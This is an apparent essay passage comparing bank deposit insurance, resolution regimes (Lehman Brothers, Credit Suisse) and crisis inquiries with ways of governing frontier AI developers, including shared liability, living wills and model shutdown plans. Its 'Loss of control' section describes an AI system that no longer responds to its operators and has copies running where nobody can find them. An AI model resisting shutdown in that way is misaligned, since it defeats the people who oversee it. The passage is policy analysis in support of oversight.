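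A run can happen in this example even though the bank has made no bad loans and its depositors have made no mistakes. If all the depositors expect only the 25 to withdraw, only those 25 do, but if they all expect a run, their withdrawals cause one. Waiting becomes a bad idea only when more than half the depositors expect trouble, so Diamond argues that a run needs a signal that nearly everyone sees and believes the others see too. A newspaper story can be enough even if many readers know it is false, because they may expect other people to act on it. For the same reason, he thinks it makes sense for a bank to have a lobby large enough that passers-by never see a queue in the street.

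### A promise that works without payment

The bank can stop the run by announcing that it will pay only the first 25 people who ask. Everyone else can then count on $1.813, so nobody panics. But a real bank does not know how many of its depositors will need their money. If 35 of them did, it would have to turn ten away.

Deposit insurance avoids this. An insurer guarantees $1.28 to everyone who withdraws early and $1.813 to everyone who waits, whatever the others do, so people who can wait always do better by waiting. Only the 25 withdraw early, the bank pays them from its own assets, and the insurer pays nothing.

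The insurer still has to be able to pay. If all 100 withdrew anyway, it would have to cover the missing $28. A private insurer might fail in the same run, or it might have to hold so much cash that the financial system could no longer offer the smoother deal. Diamond's solution is government insurance. A government has the power to tax, which he defines as "the ability to take resources without prior contracts", so it can promise to cover very large losses without holding reserves against them.

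The guarantee acts before any failure by changing what depositors do, but it works only because they believe that a payer will exist afterwards. That payer may never have to pay. During the 2008 crisis, officials feared that Citigroup, then the third-largest bank in the United States, would fail. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026), the authorities partially guaranteed $306 billion of its assets, received stock and warrants in return, and never paid out on the guarantee. The guarantee was one part of a larger rescue, so Citigroup's survival can't be credited to it alone.

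An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the model owes more to myths about American banking than to its history. The essay favors the interpretation that the 1933 panic was "a run on the dollar", in which people withdrew money from banks they considered sound because they expected Franklin Roosevelt to devalue the dollar and wanted gold instead. If that is right, a promise to repay deposits in dollars would not have reassured them. More generally, a guarantee can do much less to calm people who doubt what backs it than people who doubt only their bank.

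### The American fund and its bills

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US government agency, insures deposits up to $250,000. It draws on the Deposit Insurance Fund. Banks finance the fund through regular premiums, and the US Treasury backs it.

Shah, in *FDIC-Insured Banks' Q3 Earnings Grow Y/Y, Asset Quality Holds Steady*, puts the deposit insurance fund at $163.5 billion at the end of September 2026, or 1.50% of insured deposits. A fund of this size could not repay depositors if a large part of the banking system failed at once, so it relies on most banks surviving.

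The deposit insurance fund can easily cover an ordinary bank failure. When Tioga-Franklin Savings Bank closed in August 2026, the FDIC expected to lose $5.5 million, as Sanneh (2026) reports in *Fifth bank fails in 2026 as drip of small-bank closures continues*. The fund earned $1.3 billion in interest in the third quarter of that year, so the expected loss was less than half a day's interest.

A systemic crisis can exhaust the deposit insurance fund. The fund's balance went negative after the 2008 crisis, according to FDIC chairman Travis Hill, cited in Traders Union's *FDIC outlines bank resolution overhaul and assessment cuts*. It also fell below its legal minimum in 2020 (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). That minimum is now 1.35% of insured deposits, and *Designated Reserve Ratio for 2026* (Felton, November 2025) recommended that the FDIC keep its longer-term target at 2%. Failed banks stop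 paying premiums, so the surviving banks have to refill the fund.

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, a New York bank, failed on the same weekend in 2023. At the end of 2022, they had about $231 billion in deposits above the insurance limit. The government feared that uninsured depositors would run on other banks too, so it decided to protect all depositors at the two that failed. The law allows this when the cheapest way of handling a failure would endanger financial stability, but it also requires the FDIC to recover the cost from the banking industry (FDIC, 2025).

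The FDIC's *Special Assessment Pursuant to Systemic Risk Determination* set out an extra levy on banks. Each quarter a bank paid 3.36 basis points (hundredths of 1%) of the uninsured deposits it had held at the end of 2022, not counting the first $5 billion. A bank with $25 billion of uninsured deposits therefore paid on $20 billion, or about $6.7 million a quarter and $54 million over the planned eight quarters.

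With its November 2023 rule, the FDIC aimed to raise $16.3 billion. By March 2024 it expected protecting the uninsured depositors to cost $19.2 billion, but by September 2025 it had lowered its estimate to $16.7 billion. It then reduced the last instalment, due in early 2026, to avoid collecting too much. The Congressional Research Service still gave the cost as $16.7 billion in July 2026.

The $16.7 billion bill went to 110 banks, which did not include SVB or Signature. The Congressional Research Service points out that if the law had insured all deposits from the start, the two banks would have paid in advance towards the cost of that protection. The rescue may have prevented a wider run, or the other banks might have coped without it. The surviving banks could afford the bill. By Shah's figures, American banks earned $84.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the bill equals about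 18 days of the industry's profit.

### Moral hazard and the price of risk

The main objection to deposit insurance, as to bailouts, is moral hazard. Depositors who cannot lose have no reason to care what the bank does with their money, and the owners can exploit this. Take an invented bank with $5 of capital and $95 of insured deposits, which pay no interest. It can invest the $100 in two ways:

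| | Value after a year | Owners' average share | Insurer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe loans | $104 | $9 | $0 |
| Gamble | $120 or $70, equally likely | $12.50 | $12.50 |

The gamble yields $95 on average, $9 less than the loans, but the owners prefer it because they keep $25 if it succeeds and the insurer covers the $25 shortfall if it fails. Uninsured depositors who understood the gamble would withdraw their money or demand interest for the risk.

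The usual reply is that the insurer can charge for risk. If it charged the owners $12.50 for the gamble and nothing for the loans, the gamble would leave them with nothing on average and they would choose the loans. This works only if the insurer knows which of the two the bank is doing.

The FDIC sets premiums using indirect measures of a bank's risk. S&P Global explains that premiums for established banks with less than $10 billion in assets depend on financial ratios and CAMELS ratings, which are examiners' scores for a bank's capital, management, liquidity and other qualities. The Kansas City Fed, a regional arm of America's central bank, puts starting rates for established community banks at 5 to 32 basis points a year, or $500,000 for each $1 billion assessed at the safest banks and $3.2 million at the riskiest.

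Premiums can also reward preparation. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed a discount for large banks that make their failure easier to handle. According to Bloomberg Government's *FDIC's Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees* (2026), banks could qualify by showing that they can quickly give the agency access to their data and internal systems.

The top rate of 32 basis points is 32 cents per $100, far below the $12.50 that would deter the hypothetical bank from its gamble. Premiums this low might discourage moderate risks, but supervisors have to prevent the extreme ones, and they do not always act in time. In the 1980s, American officials often let troubled banks stay open, which in many cases made the losses larger. Congress responded in 1991 by requiring quicker and cheaper closures.

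The insurance limit is also a safeguard, because it gives large depositors a reason to watch their bank. The Congressional Research Service argues that the 2023 decision to protect large depositors at two banks weakened that reason, since few people had thought those banks too important to fail. The decision did not protect the banks' shareholders and bondholders, so investors in other banks still have reason to worry about losing money.

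### Making AI companies answer for one another

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI developers. Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, took the idea from the state guaranty associations that step in when an American insurer becomes insolvent. He modeled the formula for dividing the bill on the FDIC's.

Friedman starts from the premise that a company cannot pay for damage beyond its means. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay judgment-proof. Its victims go without most of their compensation, and, like a bank's shareholders, it has too little reason to prevent losses that fall on others. Friedman adds that companies that slow down for safety lose ground to competitors, and that regulators learn too slowly to keep up.

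Under his proposal, when a developer causes a catastrophe that it cannot fully pay for, all the other frontier developers cover the rest, each in proportion to its own riskiness. Suppose a company causes $100 billion in damage and can pay $40 billion. The other four developers, with invented risk scores of 40, 30, 20 and 10, would owe $24 billion, $18 billion, $12 billion and $6 billion. If the first of the four had halved its score beforehand, it would owe $15 billion, and the other three would make up the difference.

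Friedman suggests computing power, parameter count (a measure of a model's size) and revenue from AI products as inputs to the score. These mostly measure a company's size, so a developer could lower its score by shrinking but not by testing its models better. Friedman warns that regulations based on parameter counts may miss new designs that are dangerous at smaller sizes, and his formula could miss them too. The FDIC's formula includes examiners' opinions of each bank, and a few banks fail in most years, so the agency can check whether it was charging the right banks more. The AI formula would initially have no examiners' opinions to include and no failures to check its charges against.

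Friedman considers several points at which the other companies might have to start paying. The simplest is when the company at fault has nothing left, which keeps moral hazard low because its owners lose everything first. But he worries that bankruptcy could destroy a company that was close to an important safety discovery, or pass its staff and technology to less careful owners. The others could instead start paying once losses reach a fixed sum or a percentage of what the company can pay, or when an official decides they should. To discourage recklessness in these cases, the company at fault might have to repay its rivals over time.

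Friedman expects companies that are liable for one another to watch one another. They might agree on safety practices and outside audits, or share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in models. They might also set up a mutual insurer, owned by its members, that charged the more careful ones less. He would add an exemption from competition law if companies needed one to cooperate. He concedes that none of this works unless courts hold developers liable in the first place.

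It is important that the companies watch one another. If the others pay only after the company at fault has nothing left, that company's maximum loss is the same as it is today, so all the additional pressure has to come from its rivals. They need to know what it is doing and have some means of stopping it. A mutual insurer could make demands of its members, but a company that refused to join would still leave the rest liable for its catastrophes.

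Banks are a poor guide to how well AI developers would monitor each other if they shared the cost of a failure, because banks leave monitoring to examiners. Also, 110 banks shared the bill for the 2023 failures, at an average of about $150 million each, which gave none of them much reason to monitor SVB. Five AI developers facing a bill of tens of billions of dollars would have far more reason to monitor each other, but so small a group would have less money to cover the bill.

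### As the loss grows

Friedman gives two losses for scale. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and one estimate of the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States is $16 trillion. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that there are five developers and each could pay $100 billion. One of them is considering a safety measure that would remove a 0.1% annual chance of a disaster. The measure reduces expected liability by

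0.001 × the smaller of the damage and the money available to pay for it

| Size of the loss | Expected damage avoided, per year | Liability avoided, one company liable | Liability avoided, all five liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125 billion | $125 million | $100 million | $125 million |
| $16 trillion | $16 billion | $100 million | $500 million |
| Terminal | No meaningful sum | $0 | $0 |

In the first case, shared liability does what Friedman wants. The company at fault runs out of money with $25 billion still to pay, its four rivals pay the rest, and the victims get full compensation. Together, the five companies have as much reason to prevent the disaster as everyone else. This is close to what happened in 2023, when the surviving banks could absorb the loss.

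If a catastrophe caused $16 trillion in damage, sharing the liability would make the companies' payment five times larger, but the industry would still bear only about 3% of the damage. That $16 trillion is more than all the loans held by America's insured banks, which Shah puts at $14.2 trillion. The companies would pay nothing for damage beyond $500 billion, so they have good reason to avoid any catastrophe that would bankrupt them all, but no financial reason to make such a catastrophe smaller. The payment could well be lower, since investors might abandon every AI company after an AI disaster. Friedman's article includes no equivalent of the Treasury's support for the FDIC, so victims would depend on whatever the government chose to do.

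Friedman cites the danger of extinction as one reason for concern, and points to a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts whose median answer was a 5% chance of an extinction-level event. But his mechanism works through damages, and after an extinction no one would be left to pay or enforce them.

A deposit guarantee can calm depositors without ever paying out, because they believe the insurer would pay if their bank failed. Liability for a terminal failure can't deter developers in the same way, because they know nobody would be there to collect.

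Like capital, liability can still help prevent terminal failures when they have the same causes as survivable ones. It does not help with a danger that would cause either no damage or a terminal failure. It could even increase that danger, because a company with a limited safety budget would save more money by spending it on preventing failures that somebody could sue over.

Premiums are more promising because companies pay them before a catastrophe. Like a capital requirement that rises with measured risk, they would make dangerous projects more expensive, and a developer could earn a discount by giving outside examiners access to its systems, much as large banks may soon do. However, a government would have to impose the charge. A mutual insurer of the kind Friedman describes sets premiums to cover the claims it expects, so it would have no financial reason to charge for a terminal failure,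 from which it expects no claims.

A government would also have no record of losses from which to calculate a fair charge. It could still set the charge high enough to change what companies do, if it had another way to tell which projects were dangerous.

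## Resolution, from Lehman Brothers to Credit Suisse

Deposit insurance repays depositors, but somebody still has to deal with the failed bank. Ordinary bankruptcy does this badly because a court freezes most claims on the company while its managers or a trustee work out what is left, and creditors may wait years for their money. A furniture maker can keep trading under such a freeze, but a bank can't, because its customers need their deposits to pay wages and rent.

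Resolution is meant to do the urgent part of this work over a weekend, while markets are closed. The G20 group of large economies endorsed an international standard for resolution powers in 2011, after a crisis in which governments had mostly had to choose between bailouts and chaos.

### How a resolution works

The authority first needs legal grounds to act. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 sets the rules for large American financial companies, and *The Orderly Liquidation of Lehman Brothers Holdings Inc.* (FDIC, 2011) explains them. For most such companies, the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must each vote by two-thirds to recommend a takeover, and the Treasury secretary then decides. The secretary must find that the company is in default or in danger of default, that ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability, and that no private rescue is available. If the company's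 directors object, a court has 24 hours to rule. If the court misses the deadline, the takeover goes ahead.

The authority then removes the directors and senior managers responsible for the failure, while most of the staff keep working. It needs no consent from shareholders, creditors or the bank.

Next it allocates the losses. In a bail-in, the authority cancels the owners' shares, writes down debts that the bank owes to investors, and gives those investors new shares in exchange. Take the small bank with capital of 5, long-term debt of 15 and deposits of 80, and suppose that it loses 9 on its loans:

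| | Before | After the loss | After the bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 91 | 91 |
| Deposits | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Long-term debt | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Capital | 5 | −4 | 11 |

The old owners have lost everything. The bondholders, who were owed 15, now own a bank with capital of 11. Depositors have lost nothing, and the bank has more than twice as much capital as before the loss, although nobody has put in new money.

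The bank also has to keep functioning. Its trading partners often have the right to cancel their contracts when it fails, so the authority can suspend that right for a short time. The authority can also move the sound parts of the business into a bridge company, a temporary firm that it controls, and leave the bad assets behind. The bank still needs a lender. The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators internationally, and its review *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) stresses that new capital alone will not keep a bank open if customers are still withdrawing their money.

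Finally, the authority sells the business, returns it to the market under its new owners, or winds it down over months or years. Creditors left behind receive whatever the remaining assets fetch, in the legal order of priority.

### Plans and debt prepared in advance

None of this can be done in a weekend without preparation, so large banks write resolution plans, known as living wills. An American living will must show which legal entity runs each line of business, where the company gets its funding, who would lose money if it failed, and which computer systems and other services it cannot do without. If regulators find the plan not credible, they can impose stricter requirements on the company and eventually force it to sell parts of itself, so writing the plan can change the company long before it is in trouble.

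A bail-in also needs enough debt to write down, preferably not deposits, since the aim is to stop depositors from running. In 2015 the Financial Stability Board set a standard for total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC), which counts capital and long-term debt that investors know they may lose. The standard applies to the roughly thirty banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. Since 2022, these banks have needed TLAC of at least 18% of their risk-weighted assets and at least 6.75% of their total exposures (roughly, their assets without risk weights), though those in emerging economies had longer to comply.

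A bank must meet both minimums. One with risk-weighted assets of $600 billion and total exposures of $1,500 billion would need $108 billion under the first and about $101 billion under the second, so it would have to hold at least $108 billion. It also matters who holds the debt, because a government might hesitate to impose losses on households that had put their savings into it.

### Lehman Brothers without a plan

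Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, had made none of these preparations when it filed for bankruptcy at 1:30 a.m. on Monday 15 September 2008. It had 209 registered subsidiaries in 21 countries and was party to more than 900,000 derivatives contracts, according to Fleming and Sarkar's *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*. The insolvency laws of more than eighty jurisdictions applied to its foreign businesses.

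Lehman's managers had deliberately avoided planning for bankruptcy. They thought that news of preparations would bring it on. They also expected government help, because the government had helped with the sale of Bear Stearns, another investment bank, in March. In August they decided against hiring bankruptcy lawyers, and they hired them only five days before the filing. On the last Sunday before the filing, they were still imagining an orderly wind-down over six months.

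The damage spread to companies that had lent to Lehman. The Reserve Primary Fund, a $62 billion money market fund, held $785 million of Lehman's short-term debt, a little over 1% of its assets. Its investors asked for about $40 billion back within two days. Over the rest of that week, investors withdrew about $310 billion from American money market funds, and the Treasury offered the funds a temporary guarantee.

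On the day Lehman filed for bankruptcy, the price of its senior bonds implied that creditors would recover about 30 cents on the dollar, and a month later it implied 9 cents, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Creditor Recovery in Lehman's Bankruptcy* (2019). Fleming and Sarkar put the actual recovery at 28%, which was low compared with similar failures. They cite an estimate that the abrupt filing destroyed up to $75 billion of value, much of it in derivatives that Lehman could otherwise have unwound. Others dispute the estimate because some trading partners had overstated their claims and courts later reduced them.

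### The 97-cent estimate

In 2011 the FDIC described how it would have handled Lehman with the powers of the Dodd-Frank Act. In this scenario, FDIC staff start work inside Lehman after Bear Stearns collapses in March 2008. In the spring, regulators tell the directors that there will be no bailout, and could set a July deadline for selling the company or raising capital. If that fails, the FDIC holds an auction in August. Barclays, a British bank that nearly bought Lehman in reality, wins the auction and takes over most of the business when Lehman fails.

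The FDIC concluded that general creditors would have received about 97 cents on the dollar. Lehman's parent company had assets of $210 billion, funded by $20 billion of shareholders' equity, $15 billion of subordinated debt (which takes losses before other debt) and $175 billion of other liabilities. Potential buyers had doubts about $50–70 billion of the assets, and the FDIC assumed that these would lose $40 billion. Equity and subordinated debt would absorb the first $35 billion, leaving the other creditors to lose $5 billion, about 3% of what they were owed.

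The result is sensitive to its assumptions. Here are three variations on the same balance sheet:

| Assumption | Recovery for general creditors |
|---|---|
| FDIC's case: doubtful assets lose $40 billion | 97 cents |
| As above, and the other $140 billion of assets fall by 10% | 89 cents |
| All $70 billion of doubtful assets prove worthless | 80 cents |
| FDIC's case, plus $100 billion of claims on the parent's guarantees | 62 cents |

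The last row uses an invented figure for a real risk. The parent had guaranteed many of its subsidiaries' derivatives, and the FDIC's estimate explicitly assumes that nobody would claim on those guarantees. That assumption is plausible only if Barclays takes them over.

Kroener (2012), in *Comment on Orderly Liquidation under Title II of Dodd-Frank and Chapter 14*, also objected to most of the other assumptions. The FDIC assumed it would have known facts about Lehman's assets that investigators established only after the failure. It assumed that foreign regulators and courts would cooperate, but a good deal of money was trapped in foreign subsidiaries. It also assumed that assets nobody had yet questioned would keep their value in a panic. The FDIC could have run short of money too, because the law limits its borrowing to 10% of the company's assets (about $64 billion on Lehman's consolidated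 figures for May 2008) until somebody has valued them. FDIC staff thought they could get around this limit by guaranteeing other lenders' loans.

Both sides had an interest in the result. The FDIC was defending powers it had just received, and Kroener was arguing for a new kind of bankruptcy that would make those powers less necessary. His objections to the FDIC's number still seem right to me, since it is close to the best anyone could have hoped for. They weaken the FDIC's broader claim less. Even 62 cents is more than twice what creditors received, which supports the view that planning would have saved them a lot of money.

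Most of the benefit comes from the six months before the failure. The FDIC's experience with ordinary banks suggests that preparation can prevent a failure, because managers look harder for a buyer once officials arrive to prepare for the bank's closure. Between 1995 and 2007 the agency prepared to resolve 150 institutions, and only 56 of them failed. From 2008 to 2010, when buyers were scarce, 110 of 432 still avoided failure. Some of these banks would surely have recovered without the preparation.

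### Credit Suisse with a plan

By 2023 the rules that were missing when Lehman failed were in place, and Credit Suisse was their first serious test on a global bank. In early October 2022, after downgrades and rumours on social media, its customers withdrew up to 15 billion francs a day. The bank met the withdrawals from its own 230 billion francs of liquid assets. The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) began intensive crisis talks with foreign regulators that year and spent months preparing a bail-in.

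The second run on Credit Suisse began on Wednesday 15 March 2023, the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed. That evening the central bank and FINMA said publicly that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. By Sunday FINMA had judged that the bank was no longer viable, although its capital ratios were still above the minimum.

FINMA had a resolution order ready for that Sunday. It would have wiped out the shareholders, converted more than 50 billion francs of debt into shares and replaced the management. The bank would have reopened on Monday with ordinary capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, a very high ratio. FINMA preferred a full bail-in to a partial one because a weak bank might use up a smaller amount of new capital while trying to win back its customers, leaving bankruptcy as the only option.

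The Swiss government chose a merger with UBS instead. BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) recounts that the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said she had little choice and did not want Switzerland to experiment by being the first country to close a global bank. An emergency decree removed the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on the merger. UBS gave up the state's guarantee in August without having used it.

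The merger spared the holders of those 50 billion francs of debt, but not the owners of Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds. These bonds count towards a bank's capital, and the bank must write them off in circumstances set out in the contract. FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off all of them, about 16 billion francs at face value and about 5 billion at the previous Friday's market prices. Shareholders, who should lose everything before any bondholder loses anything, received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs. A resolution would have left both the shareholders and the AT1 owners with nothing.

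### Did the plan work?

The Financial Stability Board concluded in October 2023 that the Credit Suisse episode showed the resolution framework was sound, because the Swiss authorities had a workable alternative to the merger. This conclusion is generous, since the authorities chose the merger and the alternative was never tested. The board's members include the authorities that designed the framework, and it consulted those that had handled the failures when preparing its review.

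Its own evidence is more mixed. Foreign regulators confirmed that they were ready to support the bail-in, and FINMA had reduced the time it needed to five days. But American law treats the exchange of bonds for shares as a sale of securities, and staff at the US securities regulator thought a bank would struggle to compile the necessary disclosures over a weekend. No one had planned to sell Credit Suisse to another bank as part of a resolution, so the merger had to take place outside the framework.

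The largest disagreement was about how a bail-in would have affected other banks. Swiss authorities feared that heavy losses for bondholders, days after several American banks had failed, could spread the panic. Thirteen large investors whom the board interviewed that July said that markets had expected a resolution and regarded Credit Suisse's troubles as specific to that bank. Investors may have been calmer in July than they would have been in March, so the interviews can't settle the question. The resolution plan was still useful, though it was never used, because it gave the government a fallback if UBS decided not to buy the bank.

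Each merger also leaves fewer banks able to rescue the next one that fails. UBS could rescue Credit Suisse, but Switzerland has no comparable bank to rescue UBS. The board warned that repeated takeovers of this kind make large banks larger, and that the largest may find no buyer.

In December 2024, a Swiss parliamentary commission of inquiry blamed the collapse of Credit Suisse chiefly on years of mismanagement at the bank. But it also criticised FINMA for allowing the bank generous relief from capital requirements, and the government for being slow to create a legal basis for emergency lending. It accepted that the authorities had prevented a global financial crisis in March 2023.

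In October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled that FINMA had no sufficient legal basis for writing off the bonds, because the contracts' conditions for a write-off had not been met. Credit Suisse was short of cash and confidence, but it still had enough capital. The court did not decide whether the bondholders should get their money back, and FINMA appealed to the Federal Supreme Court.

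Meanwhile, in June 2025, the government proposed that UBS should fully back its foreign subsidiaries with its own capital, which the government estimated would take about $26 billion more. UBS objected to the cost. The change needed an act of parliament, and the government did not expect it to take effect before 2028, after which UBS would have several more years to comply.

The decision took a weekend, and these arguments about it have gone on for years. Bank regulators can act before the legality is settled because someone can still repay the holders of a bond that was wrongly written off.

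### What resolution depends on

Four conditions made an orderly failure conceivable for Credit Suisse and very hard for Lehman:

- **The failing entity can be separated from everything else.** Lehman's American brokerage owned computer systems that the whole group used, and employed staff who worked for its foreign subsidiaries.
- **Somebody else can provide its services.** UBS could take over Credit Suisse's accounts, and a bridge company can run a business until a buyer appears.
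- **There is time to act.** FINMA needed five days, after months of preparation.
- **The entity cannot resist the authority.** Lehman's managers could refuse to plan, but under the later law they could not have stopped a takeover for more than a day.

The authority also needs a functioning state that can lend money and enforce contracts. An AI developer's failure could meet all of these conditions or none of them.

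### When an AI company goes bankrupt

Resolution could work well for a developer that runs out of money. Its customers may have built hospital software or fraud checks on its models, and they would need continued access or time to switch. A living will could list the customers who depend on each model, the data centres that run it, and the staff needed to keep it running. For a few weeks, the law could stop suppliers from cancelling their contracts, just as it temporarily stops a failed bank's trading partners from cancelling theirs. A bridge company could run the models until a buyer took over.

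Mehta says little about insolvency itself. Two parts of the banking design would need to change for AI developers. Bail-in works only to the extent that a company has long-term debt. A developer funded mainly by shareholders would have to set money aside in advance to pay for electricity and essential staff during a wind-down.

The other change is to how assets are sold. A bankruptcy court or an FDIC receiver tries to get the best price for creditors, which is reasonable when the assets are mortgages. But a frontier developer's main asset may be its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anybody who obtains a copy can run or alter the model, and nobody can reliably recover every copy. The highest bidder might also be the least careful. A wind-down plan would therefore need to specify who may buy the weights, who guards them in the meantime, and when to destroy them, even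 if creditors lose money.

All this assumes that the company has failed but its models still do what their operators tell them. In that case, customers can complain, courts can divide up what is left, and the next plan can be better.

### Retiring a model, or shutting it down in an emergency

In Mehta's direct equivalent of a living will, which covers a model instead of a company, developers would commit in advance to a way of safely interrupting or retiring a dangerous model. Like a bank's living will, the plan is meant to expose hidden dependencies so that they can be fixed before a crisis. For example, a company might discover that its own security monitoring runs on the model it may need to switch off.

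The comparison with banking is close for planned retirement, because there is plenty of time, users can move to another model, and the developer is in charge throughout. Emergency shutdown is harder, partly because it interrupts services without warning. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down promptly, to describe when they would do so, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The shutdown duty would have covered only models and copies under the developer's control, not weights that someone had stolen or the developer had published.

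The bill would have made shutdown plans compulsory. Mehta would start with a voluntary pilot, and he acknowledges that neither of the American agencies he has in mind has a mandate to enforce even AI incident reporting. He also notes that in 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, replaced its earlier commitments to pause with published safety roadmaps and risk reports, which he thinks strengthens the case for formal plans. FINMA did not need Credit Suisse's permission to act, but an AI company can decline to carry out its plan until a law provides otherwise.

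Powers strong enough to fix this would also carry risks. Kroener complained that the FDIC can favour some creditors over others with little judicial oversight. Similarly, an agency able to switch off any company's models could use that power against firms that had displeased the government. Mehta suggests judicial review, limits on the use of reported data, and laws that expire unless legislators renew them. For a shutdown, a court hearing within 24 hours, as in the Dodd-Frank Act, might be a workable compromise if the model stays off while the judge decides.

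### Loss of control

Legal powers are enough against a company because its managers obey court orders or the police make them, but they are not enough if an AI system has stopped responding to its operators. Resolution requires that the failing entity cannot resist, and such a system fails that condition by definition. It may also fail the other conditions if copies are running in places nobody has identified or if it acts within minutes. If a resolution authority stepped in at that point, the operators could no longer carry out its instructions.

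A shutdown plan for this danger is useful only if it takes effect before a terminal loss of control. Bank regulators also try to act early, which is why American law allows a takeover when a company is in danger of default. But they usually aim to act early enough to save some value for creditors. If they are a few days late, as they arguably were with Credit Suisse, the loss grows, but somebody can still pay it.

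The plan therefore depends mostly on the choice of trigger. Credit Suisse's capital ratios still looked fine on the day FINMA judged it unviable, so even a reasonable measure can miss the problem. Mehta would let some controls tighten automatically when a model crosses a danger threshold announced in advance, without waiting for slower measures to catch up. That is better than convening a meeting, but it works only if the dangerous ability shows up in a test while the developer is still in control.

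An early trigger also causes false alarms. The FDIC could plan for 94 bank failures that never happened, since each bank stayed open during the planning. Shutting down a model that turns out to be harmless costs its users and developer money. The developer will say afterwards, perhaps correctly, that there was never any danger, and officials would rarely be able to prove otherwise.

For that reason I doubt a good plan would be enough. Swiss officials had a complete plan, months of warning and the support of foreign regulators, and they still preferred not to be the first to use such a plan. An official thinking of shutting down a leading AI model would have weaker evidence and would know that competing models were still running.

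A government could depend less on that official's willingness to act by requiring developers to get fresh permission whenever a model became markedly more capable or gained access to more systems, and to withdraw the model if the permission lapsed. If the official hesitated, the model would then stop instead of continuing to run. This would regularly interrupt models that were safe, and the companies affected would press for permission to become a formality.

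## Inquiries after banking crises, from Pecora to Silicon Valley Bank

Regulators often learn that a rule was too weak when a bank fails under it. Investigators then explain the failure, and legislators or officials rewrite the rules. The assumption that regulators learn from failure depends on this sequence working. Banking is a fair test, because banks have failed many times and investigators have had plenty of time and access to the banks' records and managers.

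### The Pecora hearings

About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. A Senate committee began investigating Wall Street in the spring of 1932 but achieved little until it hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, as chief counsel in January 1933.

Within a month Pecora was questioning Charles Mitchell, the chairman of National City Bank, a forerunner of Citigroup. Mitchell admitted that he had sold shares to his wife at a loss in 1929 and had paid no income tax that year. Pecora also established that the bank's securities arm had sold the public about $90 million of Peruvian bonds, although its own staff had warned that Peru was a bad debtor. Mitchell resigned within days. The hearings continued until May 1934, and Congress passed three major laws while they were going on or just afterwards:

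- The Securities Act of May 1933 made companies disclose the relevant facts when they sold securities to the public.
- The Banking Act of June 1933, known as Glass–Steagall, separated deposit-taking from most securities business and created the FDIC.
- The Securities Exchange Act of June 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Pecora became one of its first commissioners.

The Pecora hearings are the classic case of an inquiry turning a failure into rules, though they contributed more to public anger than to the ideas behind the rules. Senator Carter Glass had proposed separating commercial and investment banking in 1932, before Pecora joined the inquiry.

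The lesson may also have been partly wrong. Kroszner and Rajan (1994), in *Is the Glass–Steagall Act Justified?*, compared bonds that commercial banks' securities arms had underwritten in the 1920s with similar bonds from independent investment banks. The commercial banks' bonds defaulted less often, the opposite of what we would expect if the banks had been dumping bad debts on their customers. Congress repealed most of the separation in 1999, but it has kept deposit insurance and the disclosure rules for over ninety years.

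### A commission that reported after the law

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in May 2009 to explain the crisis of the previous two years. It had ten members, six chosen by Democrats and four by Republicans. They and their staff interviewed more than 700 witnesses and published their report in January 2011. By then Congress had already passed its main response to the crisis, the Dodd–Frank Act, which President Obama signed six months before the report came out.

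Waiting might not have helped much, because the commissioners disagreed about the causes. The six Democratic appointees concluded that the crisis had been avoidable and blamed weak regulation, reckless management and excessive borrowing. Three Republican appointees, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, objected that this explanation focused too much on the United States. Several European countries with different rules had also had housing bubbles and bank failures, so the three put more weight on a worldwide credit bubble.

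The fourth Republican appointee, Peter Wallison, blamed American housing policy. He argued that the government had encouraged about 27 million subprime or otherwise risky mortgages, partly through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies it had chartered to support home lending. The majority replied that among borrowers with low credit scores, about 6% of those whose loans Fannie and Freddie had bought or guaranteed were seriously behind on payments at the end of 2008, compared with 28% of those whose loans Wall Street had packaged into securities. This is strong evidence against Wallison's account, though he disputed how the majority classified the loans.

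The largest financial inquiry since Pecora's did not settle which of these explanations was right, and they imply different laws. A legislator who accepted the majority's explanation would tighten supervision, while one who accepted Wallison's would shrink the government's role in housing.

### An inquiry that nobody has to call

Politicians chose to hold both of those inquiries, but American law also requires an inquiry after some bank failures. In 1991 Congress amended the Federal Deposit Insurance Act to require the inspector general of a failed bank's federal supervisor to investigate any failure that causes a "material loss" to the deposit insurance fund. An inspector general is an internal watchdog with some independence from the agency's leaders.

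The threshold is now an estimated loss of more than $50 million. The inspector general must establish why the failure was so costly, review how the agency had supervised the bank, and recommend changes where appropriate. Tioga-Franklin's expected loss of $5.5 million is far below the threshold. Silicon Valley Bank's loss, estimated at $16.1 billion in May 2023, was more than 300 times the threshold.

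The duty is automatic, so an agency cannot avoid scrutiny by declining to ask questions. But only a loss to a fund triggers the duty, so it does not apply when a bank comes within a day of collapse and recovers.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

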